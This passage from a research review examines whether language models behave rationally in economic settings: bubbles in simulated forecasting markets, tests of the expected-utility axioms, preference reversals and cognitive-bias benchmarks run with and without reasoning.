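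Even with reasoning off, however, agents wrote a justification before each forecast, so the experiment compared a short explanation alone with a short explanation plus a long stretch of reasoning. The researchers tested only one model this way, and only with reasoning on or off, so the result does not show whether still more reasoning would make the bubbles larger or remove them.

Qwen3-14B is less rational with reasoning when judged by bubbles, but slightly more rational when judged by the share of biased agents, which is 75% with reasoning and 90% without. The difference in biased agents is less certain because the six agents in a market face the same prices and so are not independent observations.

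The bubble score is the better guide here because the Mincer-Zarnowitz test detects bias without measuring how large the errors are. Even small systematic errors are easy to detect in a quiet market, while a large bias can be hard to detect in a bubble because prices swing by hundreds. Among the 15 models, the ones that formed bubbles had mean squared errors 1,000 to 10,000 times those of the others, so their typical errors were roughly 30 to 100 times as large.

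The test can also label an agent biased when its forecasts are merely noisy. If six agents each forecast 60 plus independent random noise, the price stays close to 60 and is unrelated to any agent's earlier forecast of it, so α₁ is near 0 instead of 1 and the test counts the agents as biased. This may explain some of the high bias scores among models that formed no bubbles. GPT-4.1, for instance, had an average price of 60, yet 81% of its agents counted as biased. The researchers also split the errors into disagreement between agents and an error common to all six. Disagreement was the larger part for these models, but most of them also had a common error, which noise doesn't explain.

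The researchers suggest that reasoning causes bubbles by encouraging non-linear extrapolation. In runs with bubbles, the models' justifications more often used non-linear methods, such as assuming a constant percentage growth, and less often included a fundamental value. The extra instruction to consider quadratic and exponential trends tests this idea, and it produced bubbles in about half the runs with reasoning off. But the instruction also included a request to take time and think step by step, so it may have worked partly by lengthening the written justification. The researchers acknowledge that it may have had effects besides non-linear extrapolation.

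The price equation suggests that a much smaller change in forecasting could be enough. Suppose the first two prices are 50 and 52. An agent who adds the latest change once forecasts 54. An agent who notices that the forecast is for two periods later adds it twice and forecasts 56. If all six agents always use the first rule, the price rises to about 69, then oscillates around 60 in slowly shrinking swings. If all six use the second, it passes 400 in period 9 and 700 in period 10. The price accelerates because each period's price is almost what the agents forecast for the period after it. The price settles if the agents add less than 1.05 times the latest change and explodes if they add more.

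The second rule correctly continues a straight line, and its bubble takes about as long to peak as Qwen3-14B's did. Reasoning may therefore have caused bubbles by improving the model's arithmetic without correcting its mistaken assumption that trends continue. Researchers could check this by showing Qwen3-14B the same price history with reasoning on and off and comparing how far it extends the trend.

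### Does "middling capability" explain the bubbles?

The researchers attribute the differences between models to two conditions for forming a bubble. A model must be capable enough to use sophisticated extrapolation, but not so capable that it works out the fundamental value and forecasts that instead. It must also tend to forecast aggressively.

They measured capability with an index of three tests: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), AIME 25 (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). To measure aggressiveness, meaning how strongly a model extrapolates, they showed every model the same six prices, which rose from 53.65 to 67.47 at a slowly increasing rate, and averaged each model's five forecasts for period 8. Models low on both measures formed no bubbles but were biased. Highly capable models generally forecast 60, regardless of how strongly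 they extrapolated in the price test. The models that formed bubbles had intermediate capability and extrapolated strongly.

This is a plausible description of the 15 models, but weak evidence about cause. The models differ in size, training and developer, and the researchers did not independently define "middling" before they saw which models formed bubbles. With two measures and only 15 points, a region that contains the five bubble-forming models is easy to find. Qwen3-32B fits the description well, since it is larger than Qwen3-14B and formed fewer bubbles, but o3 fits poorly because it formed a bubble in every run, even though the researchers count it among the frontier or near-frontier models elsewhere in the study.

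The capability index also partly reflects reasoning, because reasoning raises scores on tests like these. Qwen3-14B would presumably score lower with its reasoning off, so switching reasoning on may move it from low to middling capability, which would make the same-weights result compatible with the account. If so, still more reasoning should eventually make the bubbles disappear.

The study does not test that prediction, because the researchers ran every model with adjustable effort at the medium setting. Testing the same models at several effort settings would be more informative than adding more models. If the account is right, GPT-5 Mini might form bubbles at low effort, and o3 might stop forming them at high effort. If GPT-5 Mini stays near 60 at every setting, its training probably matters more than the length of its reasoning.

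### When the other agents are different

Agents can easily look rational in a market of identical models, because if they all forecast 60, then 60 is the correct forecast. The same forecast can be badly wrong when other agents forecast differently. If five agents forecast 300 and the sixth forecasts 60, the average forecast is 260 and the price is 250.5, so an agent who had forecast 60 for that period would earn nothing.

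Economists call someone who always forecasts the fundamental value a fundamentalist. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, stress that this differs from rational expectations, because a rational agent accounts for how other agents behave. As long as the others follow a trend, the rational forecast follows it too.

*Machine Spirits* tested this by placing one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini among five Qwen3-14B agents with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. The table shows average earnings per period, out of a maximum of 1,300, and the average shape of the bubbles.

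| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Qwen3-14B's earnings | Periods to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from the fundamental value to the trend, blending the two before it abandoned the fundamental value. It earned less than the Qwen3-14B agents in the same market, although it looked far more rational in a market of its own copies. Gemini 3 Flash quickly began to estimate what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned the most, but the bubbles became sharper. It may have had an unfair advantage, since it sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions. Both models earned far less than a fully rational agent would have, because that agent would anticipate the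 others almost perfectly.

These results make it harder to rank models by rationality. Gemini 3 Flash had no biased agents when it played against itself, but it did not meet the same standard against Qwen3-14B. The change that brought its forecasts closer to rational expectations also made the market less stable, so a market's volatility is a poor measure of how rational one agent in it is.

In another test, the researchers combined six models, only two of which form bubbles in markets of their own. Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs. In 12% of runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and a bubble formed later. The two models that normally forecast 60 must have adapted here too, because the price could not have passed 660 if they had kept to 60, and the peaks were well above that. A short test of a single model, or a test that stopped halfway through a mixed market, would therefore have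 missed some of the bubbles.

### Earlier markets with calmer traders

Most earlier experiments found that markets were calmer with language models than with people. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which reasons before answering, in two forecasting markets. High forecasts raised the price in the first market, as in the one above. They lowered it in the second, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and create a surplus. The equilibrium price was 60 in both, but if everyone forecast 70, the price would be about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second.

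The models followed trends in the first market and not in the second, as people do. With GPT-4, the price in the first market quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. One GPT-3.5 bubble began to burst when an agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to random variation in the model's output.

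Other researchers have used markets in which agents place buy and sell orders. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each agent some cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5% and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7, which made a share's fundamental value 0.7/0.05 = 14. The experimenters bought back all shares at that price at the end, so the value stayed at 14 throughout. They ran markets made up of 20 copies of one model, and 19 markets made up of people.

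*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a similar market with 14 models, and its results were less reassuring. Averaged over all its markets, prices rose above the share's fundamental value of 14 and then fell back, as in bubbles among human traders. The table gives the mean squared gap between price and fundamental value, so a figure of 100 means a typical gap of 10.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
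|---|---|---|
| People | 429.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 113.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 106.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 49.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | – |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | – |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 | – | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | – | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.001 |

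Every model in the table priced the share closer to its fundamental value than people did, although the two studies used markets of different lengths. The models differed greatly, even within a family. Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while its same-sized successor, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the share almost perfectly. Neither has a separate reasoning mode, so something other than reasoning tokens must explain the gap.

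Models can also form bubbles in these markets without a reasoning mode. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst performers in Ouyang and Sui's study but never reached the bubble threshold in the forecasting market of *Machine Spirits*, so the design of the market matters as well as the model. In both trading studies, the agents had to write down plans and observations before placing orders, but this did not reliably keep prices near 14.

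Ouyang and Sui also found that when the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, agents' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about 6 points higher. Extrapolating like this is an error when past values predict nothing and forecasts don't affect the series, but it can be right for a while in a market where others also extrapolate. The size of the relationship therefore doesn't show by itself how irrational the forecasts were. Prompts designed to suppress specific biases reduced the bubbles, and prompts designed to amplify those biases made the bubbles larger.

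Calm behavior can also be irrational. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding study in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset after seeing a private signal of its value and the history of earlier trades. Four language models followed their own signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee call these decisions rational, but they also found that the models relied too much on their own signals, given that earlier trades reveal something about what other traders know.

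The models' good results also depended on how the researchers labelled the signals. The models did well when green meant the value was probably high and red meant it was probably low. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two colors, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the information was the same.

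## Tests of consistent choice

Researchers can compare a choice between two gambles with stated odds directly with expected utility because, unlike the best forecast in a market, it does not depend on what other agents do. Small open models chose more consistently with reasoning on, and four newer models did so at their highest effort setting, though some inconsistencies remained even then.

### The four axioms

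Expected utility theory deals with preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
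- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The best-known violations are of the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers €300 for certain to an 80% chance of €400. Now suppose they have only a 25% chance of playing the lottery they choose, and otherwise win nothing. The choice is then between a 25% chance of €300 and a 20% chance of €400, and many people switch to the €400. No utility function allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain €300 means that u(300) > 0.8 × u(400). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(300) > 0.2 × u(400), so this person should still prefer the €300 lottery.

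Maximising expected money is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which every extra euro adds the same utility. Suppose an agent can choose between €40 for certain and a 50% chance of €100. An agent that maximises expected money takes the gamble, which is worth €50 on average. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount takes the €40, because √40 is about 6.3 and the gamble's expected utility is half of √100, which is 5. The second agent is risk-averse, but it satisfies all four axioms.

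### Consistency with reasoning on and off

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the axioms on open models from three families. Only the Qwen3 models allowed a comparison using the same weights.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Same weights |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct version | Think version | Siblings |
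| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Only version | – | None |

The consistency score is the share of test cases in which the model's answers satisfy the axiom. The models could answer A, B or "Indifferent", and each axiom had its own test:

- For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options in opposite order, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model passed if it chose the same option both times.
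- For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options. The model failed if its preferences went in a circle. Some of these questions were about morality, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model was supposed to switch between the two options only once.
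- For independence, they checked whether a preference between two lotteries survived when they mixed both with a third.

Reasoning models scored higher across families and sizes. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, was not a reasoning model, so reasoning seems to have mattered more than size here. However, Llama 3.1 is also the oldest of the three families.

These tests are easier to pass than the word "rationality" suggests. A model that picked A or B at random would pass three-quarters of the transitivity tests, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The continuity and independence prompts also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass them by following it and doing the arithmetic. In the sample independence question, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who prefers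 more money would choose the option with the $30 payoff, so this question could not detect the switch from €300 to €400 described above. Part of the improvement may come from better calculation instead of more stable preferences.

The score also depends only on the final answer. When asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

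### Expected money as the default

In their other tasks, Tak and colleagues did not tell the models what to maximise. In one task, the models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B almost always took the gamble when its expected value was higher and almost never when it was lower. Models without reasoning often made choices that hardly depended on the expected value. The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices of Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, and found that the model valued money in proportion to the amount and weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities.

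One likely reason is that the prompt includes everything needed to calculate expected money but nothing about how the user feels about risk. The axioms permit maximizing expected money but do not require it, and they do not determine whether it is the right standard for someone else's money.

The same model was much less consistent in tasks that could not be solved with one multiplication. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B would pay an average of $7.89 for small objects such as a mug, but would sell them for $5.17. A trader could sell it an object, buy it back and make $2.72 on average each time. People usually make the opposite error and ask more for things they own than they would pay for them. Every model in the study set its selling prices below its buying prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of the price that would benefit them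 most.

In Qwen3-4B's answers, the compensation required also fell as the wait got longer, which makes no sense if money now is worth more than money later. In Qwen3-8B's answers it rose, as expected, with reasoning on or off. The larger size seems to have helped in this task, and reasoning was not necessary.

### Emotion in the prompt and in the activations

Tak and colleagues then examined whether emotion disrupts a model's choices. They prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as fear, and used words such as "highly" to set its strength. They also induced emotion by changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction in the activations that separates, for example, fearful text from neutral text, then added a multiple of that direction while the model generated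 its response. The size of the multiple set the strength of the emotion.

Both methods modestly lowered Qwen3-4B's consistency score, and stronger versions lowered it more. Their effects on risk-taking were larger. When the prompt described fear, even mild fear, the model almost never gambled at any of the odds tested. When the prompt described anger, the model gambled even when the expected value was lower than the sure amount. Changing the activations had smaller effects that were closer to those in people. Inducing fear this way made the model gamble less, but it still responded to the expected value, although very strong changes made it less responsive to the odds.

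Expected utility theory allows extreme risk aversion, so refusing gambles out of fear does not violate it. The fall in the consistency score is harder to interpret, because a model told both to act afraid and to maximise its money had conflicting instructions and may have lost points by following the first.

Much of the emotion's effect seems to come through the reasoning tokens. When the researchers changed the activations only during the reasoning, not the answer, choices in several tasks shifted about as much as before. Models with reasoning also showed human-like emotional shifts more reliably than those without. So reasoning made choices more consistent under neutral prompts, but also gave an induced emotion more opportunity to affect them.

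### Preference questions from psychology

The results of Bini and colleagues seem to point the other way. Besides the forecasting task, they gave their twelve models six preference questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, and collected 100 responses per question. For each of the large models, the table shows the percentage of responses that matched the typical human error and the percentage that the researchers classed as rational. Any remaining responses fit neither category.

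| Bias tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks to avoid a loss but not to make a gain | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Weighing losses more than gains | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
| Misweighting probabilities | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Judging a choice in isolation | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
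| Avoiding unknown odds | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Extra impatience when a reward is immediate | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

The newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than the previous generation to give a rational answer and 27 points more likely to give a human-like one. They were also 33 points less likely to give a rational answer than smaller models of the same generation. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's.

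These trends come from only six questions, so one or two unusual ones could produce them. The researchers also treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it came out a year later, so their comparison of model sizes is partly a comparison of older and newer models.

The definition of a rational answer is also too narrow in at least one question. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

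Bini and colleagues count only choosing the safe option both times as rational. But the options have equal expected values, so an agent that maximises expected money may choose either. A risk-seeking agent would gamble both times, which expected utility theory also permits. Still, in all 100 responses, three of the four models switched between the options as people tend to. Breaking ties at random would not produce this pattern, so the wording must have affected their choices.

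### Generation, reasoning or question format?

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models. They also required the models to state their choice before explaining it, so the explanation could not influence the choice.

The same problem may explain why the researchers' attempts to correct the models achieved so little. Telling the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made rational answers only about 4 percentage points more likely. On three of the questions, the researchers also gave a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility and asked for the steps, but this did not help. If the models kept to the answer format, they chose before calculating. Adding a summary of the research on human biases, with a warning to avoid them, made rational answers about 29 points less likely than with the investor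 instruction alone.

Newer models do not necessarily make more rational choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people many versions of three pairs of gambles, and compared their choices with those of an agent that maximises expected money. Among the leading models, the correlation with this agent was between 0.86 and 1 for those they class as reasoning models and below 0.5 for those they class as conversational. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both below 0.5, although they are newer than every model Bini and colleagues tested.

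The reasoning group includes GPT-5.1, which may have run with its reasoning off, the default. If so, its near-perfect result came from training, not reasoning tokens. Ge and colleagues credit training in mathematical reasoning, because in sibling pairs from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, the reasoning version came closer to maximizing expected money. But the siblings differ in both training and reasoning, so the reasoning itself may also have contributed. Tak and colleagues found that switching reasoning on in Qwen3 helps even when the weights are the same.

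Ge and colleagues also fitted a model of risk preferences to each set of choices. When the odds were stated, most of the leading language models had similar risk preferences, whether or not they were reasoning models. The main difference was that the reasoning models almost always chose the option that their fitted preferences ranked higher, while the conversational models did so less consistently. This suggests that much of the reasoning models' apparent advantage in rationality comes from choosing less randomly.

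The format of the question also matters. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, every leading model's choices moved away from maximizing expected money. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational models and most of the small open reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximizing expected money, but asking for a longer, mathematical explanation often brought them less close than the one-sentence explanation did.

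The subject of a question can determine whether a model calculates expected values. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) examined the rationales that models wrote for risky choices in different scenarios. The models calculated expected values far more often in most civilian scenarios than in military ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often calculated them even in the military scenarios, while GPT-4o rarely did so in any scenario. A Claude model with reasoning often calculated them in scenarios about business and careers, but much less often in those about geopolitics.

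Other question formats reverse the trend across generations. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a study of everyday trade-offs, such as accepting a longer wait for a discount, in which larger and newer models had more stable preferences. This is compatible with the findings of Bini and colleagues, since a model can have stable preferences and still show the biases that their questions target.

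Reasoning and question format together therefore explain the difference better than model generation does. One bias, avoiding unknown odds, appears in both sets of tests, which suggests that reasoning would not fix everything. All four large models in the table showed this bias every time. Qwen3-4B could bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or on one with an unknown mix, and with reasoning on it usually chose the first. That choice alone is not an error, because the model may believe that the second urn contains fewer red balls. It would be an error if the model also preferred the first urn when black wins, but Tak and colleagues paid out only on red, so their test cannot show whether it does. Running all six of Bini and colleagues' questions on Qwen3 with reasoning on and off would test the effect of reasoning more directly.

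### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, an experiment on preference reversals. People often choose the safer of two gambles yet put a higher price on the riskier one. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In each of 28 pairs, one gamble offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. In separate requests, the model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

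Let p be the share of requests in which the model chooses the safer gamble, and q the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, since the answers come from separate requests, but at least 45 percentage points of it, the difference between 80% and 35%, cannot be explained by chance.

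| Average of four models | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that chance cannot explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Remainder | 14.2% | 3.6% |

All four models became more consistent at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The remainder in the last row, which is the difference between the two rows above it, accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from answers becoming less random, as in the study by Ge and colleagues. The systematic mismatch between choices and prices shrank by only about a fifth.

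Some of the remaining mismatch may not be inconsistency. Several pairs had nearly equal expected values, and a model that priced both gambles the same and always chose the safer one to break the tie would score 50% on such a pair without contradicting itself. Pairs with clearly unequal expected values are a better test.

### Revealed-preference tests

Economists can also test consistency by observing what someone buys at different prices, rather than asking about gambles. Suppose apples cost €1 and loaves €2, and a shopper spends €10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends €10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only €8, so the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite.

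The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced it. The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 if there are no violations and otherwise the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The shopper's score is 0.8, because with less than €8 to spend, the shopper could not buy the other week's basket in either week.

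*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores for four models over 100 simulations each. The models divided money between risky assets in one task and between themselves and someone else in the other.

| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, averages from earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

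A literature search found no GARP test that compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The existing tests would leave little room for improvement. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, without reasoning, averaged above 0.997 in all four areas tested. A simple habit is enough to pass, since a shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two goods never violates GARP. Passing also does not show that a model maximizes expected utility, because GARP does not test the independence axiom.

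High scores may not carry over to other settings either. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews notes that the GPT-3.5 experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and expects GARP to be harder to satisfy in richer settings. Comparing a model with reasoning on and off would require such a setting, so that the model makes enough errors without reasoning for an improvement to show.

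## Decision vignettes under rising reasoning budgets

The gambles in the previous tests had stated payoffs, so a model could often choose consistently by calculating. Many decisions, such as how much of a marketing budget to spend on social media, offer less to calculate. Kraishan gave seven models 30 decisions of this kind and requested reasoning budgets from 0 to 8,192 tokens, to test whether biases shrink with more reasoning, as the comparison with human deliberation predicts. The biases did not measurably shrink, but the requested budgets had little effect on how much most of the models reasoned. The study is therefore more informative about turning reasoning on than about increasing it.

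### Thirty decisions in two versions

Kraishan used the benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They designed a test template for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management scenarios, which gave 30,000 tests. Each test pairs a control vignette with a treatment vignette that differs in one feature. A vignette is a short description of a situation that ends in a question with numbered answers. Kraishan drew five pairs at random for each of six biases and fixed the set before running any model.

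| Bias | Control version | Treatment version | Typical human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | What percentage would you allocate? | First asks whether it should be more than, say, 87% | Answer moves toward the number |
| Framing | Rate a result, given a positive figure | Same result, given the matching negative figure | Lower rating |
| Loss aversion | Choose between a sure gain and a gamble worth more on average | Same options in the opposite order | Sure gain both times |
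| Escalation of commitment | Would you change your own past decision, given evidence against it? | Same question about someone else's decision | Less willing to change one's own |
| Availability | How likely is this outcome? | Adds a recent example of the outcome | Higher estimate |
| Confirmation | How many arguments against your proposal are relevant, before you decide? | Same question after you have decided | Fewer arguments count |

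Framing and loss aversion use a 7-point scale, and the other four biases use an 11-point scale.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which counts as two models because it was tested with and without reasoning available. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each budget, and the study took 12,350 calls in total.

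### The signed bias score

For each pair of vignettes, Kraishan calculates

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

where T and C are the average option numbers chosen in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score means the answer moved in the direction typical of people. A score of 1 or −1 means that it moved across the whole scale.

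Suppose a model rates a supplier on a 7-point scale. Its average rating is 5.5 when told that 80% of deliveries arrive on time, and 4.0 when told that 20% arrive late. The difference T − C is −1.5, and dividing by 6 gives −0.25. People also give lower ratings after a negative description, so k is −1 and the score is +0.25.

Another model might rate the supplier 4.0 after the positive description and 5.5 after the negative one, for a score of −0.25. This reverses the human pattern but is no more rational. Both descriptions state the same fact, so a difference between the ratings violates invariance whichever rating is higher. Kraishan therefore compares models mainly on the magnitude of the score, |s|, which is 0.25 for both models. A company that tested only for the human error would miss the second model's error.

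The magnitude is misleading for loss aversion, however. Suppose answers run from 1 (certainly the first option) to 7 (certainly the second). A model that always prefers the gamble answers 7 when the gamble comes second and 1 when it comes first, so its magnitude is 1, the maximum, even though its preference never changed. A model that always picks the first option answers 1 both times and scores 0. A high magnitude on these items therefore indicates a stable preference, and expected utility theory permits a preference for either the sure gain or the gamble.

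Availability is a milder case. A recent example is some evidence that an outcome is likely, so a slightly higher estimate may be reasonable.

Random variation also raises the magnitude. In the original benchmark, a program that chose answers at random had an average signed score of zero but an average magnitude of 0.54. Kraishan reduces this problem by averaging ten answers per version, but a model that answered at random would still have an average magnitude above 0.1.

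### Requested and realised reasoning

Kraishan sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers, and logged how many reasoning tokens each call used. The table gives the average per call for each requested budget.

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
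| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded a budget and never came close to the two larger ones. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every positive budget, because OpenAI's models accept only an effort level and OpenRouter converts the budget into one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a requested budget of 0, and 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded the 1,024-token budget.

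These figures limit what the study can conclude. Only Claude reasoned more as its budget rose. For GPT-5.1, the three positive budgets amount to one condition repeated three times. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have no results without reasoning, so Kraishan excluded their calls at budget 0 and compared the two models with related non-reasoning models.

Kraishan therefore measured how much bias changed with each doubling of the reasoning tokens a model actually used. Even for Claude, this mostly compares reasoning on with reasoning off, because on Kraishan's logarithmic scale, going from 0 to 437 tokens counts as almost nine doublings, while going from 437 to 620 counts as half of one.

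### No measurable reduction in bias

The table compares the average magnitude of bias with and without reasoning. Positive differences mean that the reasoning model was more biased.

| Family | Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Same weights | – | – | about +0.03 | −0.024 to 0.088 |
| OpenAI | Same weights | 0.243 | 0.299 | +0.056 | −0.014 to 0.140 |
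| DeepSeek | Siblings | 0.249 | 0.275 | +0.026 | −0.013 to 0.070 |
| Qwen | Siblings | 0.287 | 0.301 | +0.015 | −0.046 to 0.079 |

In no family was the reasoning model less biased than the model without reasoning. The pooled difference was +0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074 (p = .157), so the study does not show that reasoning increases bias. A large average reduction in bias on these 30 items is unlikely, because the most favorable end of the interval is a reduction of 0.01, or about 4% of the level without reasoning.

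The loss-aversion items could be hiding a benefit on the other biases. They make up a sixth of the set, so a rise of 0.19 in their magnitude would account for the whole pooled difference. Such a rise would be an improvement if it came from more stable preferences, and reasoning did make choices between gambles more consistent in the earlier tests. Repeating the comparison without these five items would show whether reasoning reduced the other biases.

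Bias also did not reliably fall as realised reasoning grew. Claude's bias magnitude rose by 0.003 per doubling of reasoning (p = .372), or about 0.03 between no reasoning and 800 tokens. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008 per doubling, which was significant in one analysis (p = .018) but not in another (p = .184). When Kraishan examined the six biases separately, none changed reliably with reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable decline, but their reasoning varied too little to measure its effect well. Qwen3's estimated decline was 0.066 per doubling, about a fifth of its average magnitude. A real benefit of that size would be important, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = .213).

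### Did the models reverse the human biases?

The direction of the biases was more surprising, because Kraishan found a positive average score only for anchoring, while Malberg and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, reported positive averages for all six biases across 20 models. The two scores use different denominators, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan | 95% interval (Kraishan) | p, corrected for six tests |
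|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.39 | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | 0.41 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | 0.33 | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation | 0.15 | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Availability | 0.11 | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.07 | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |

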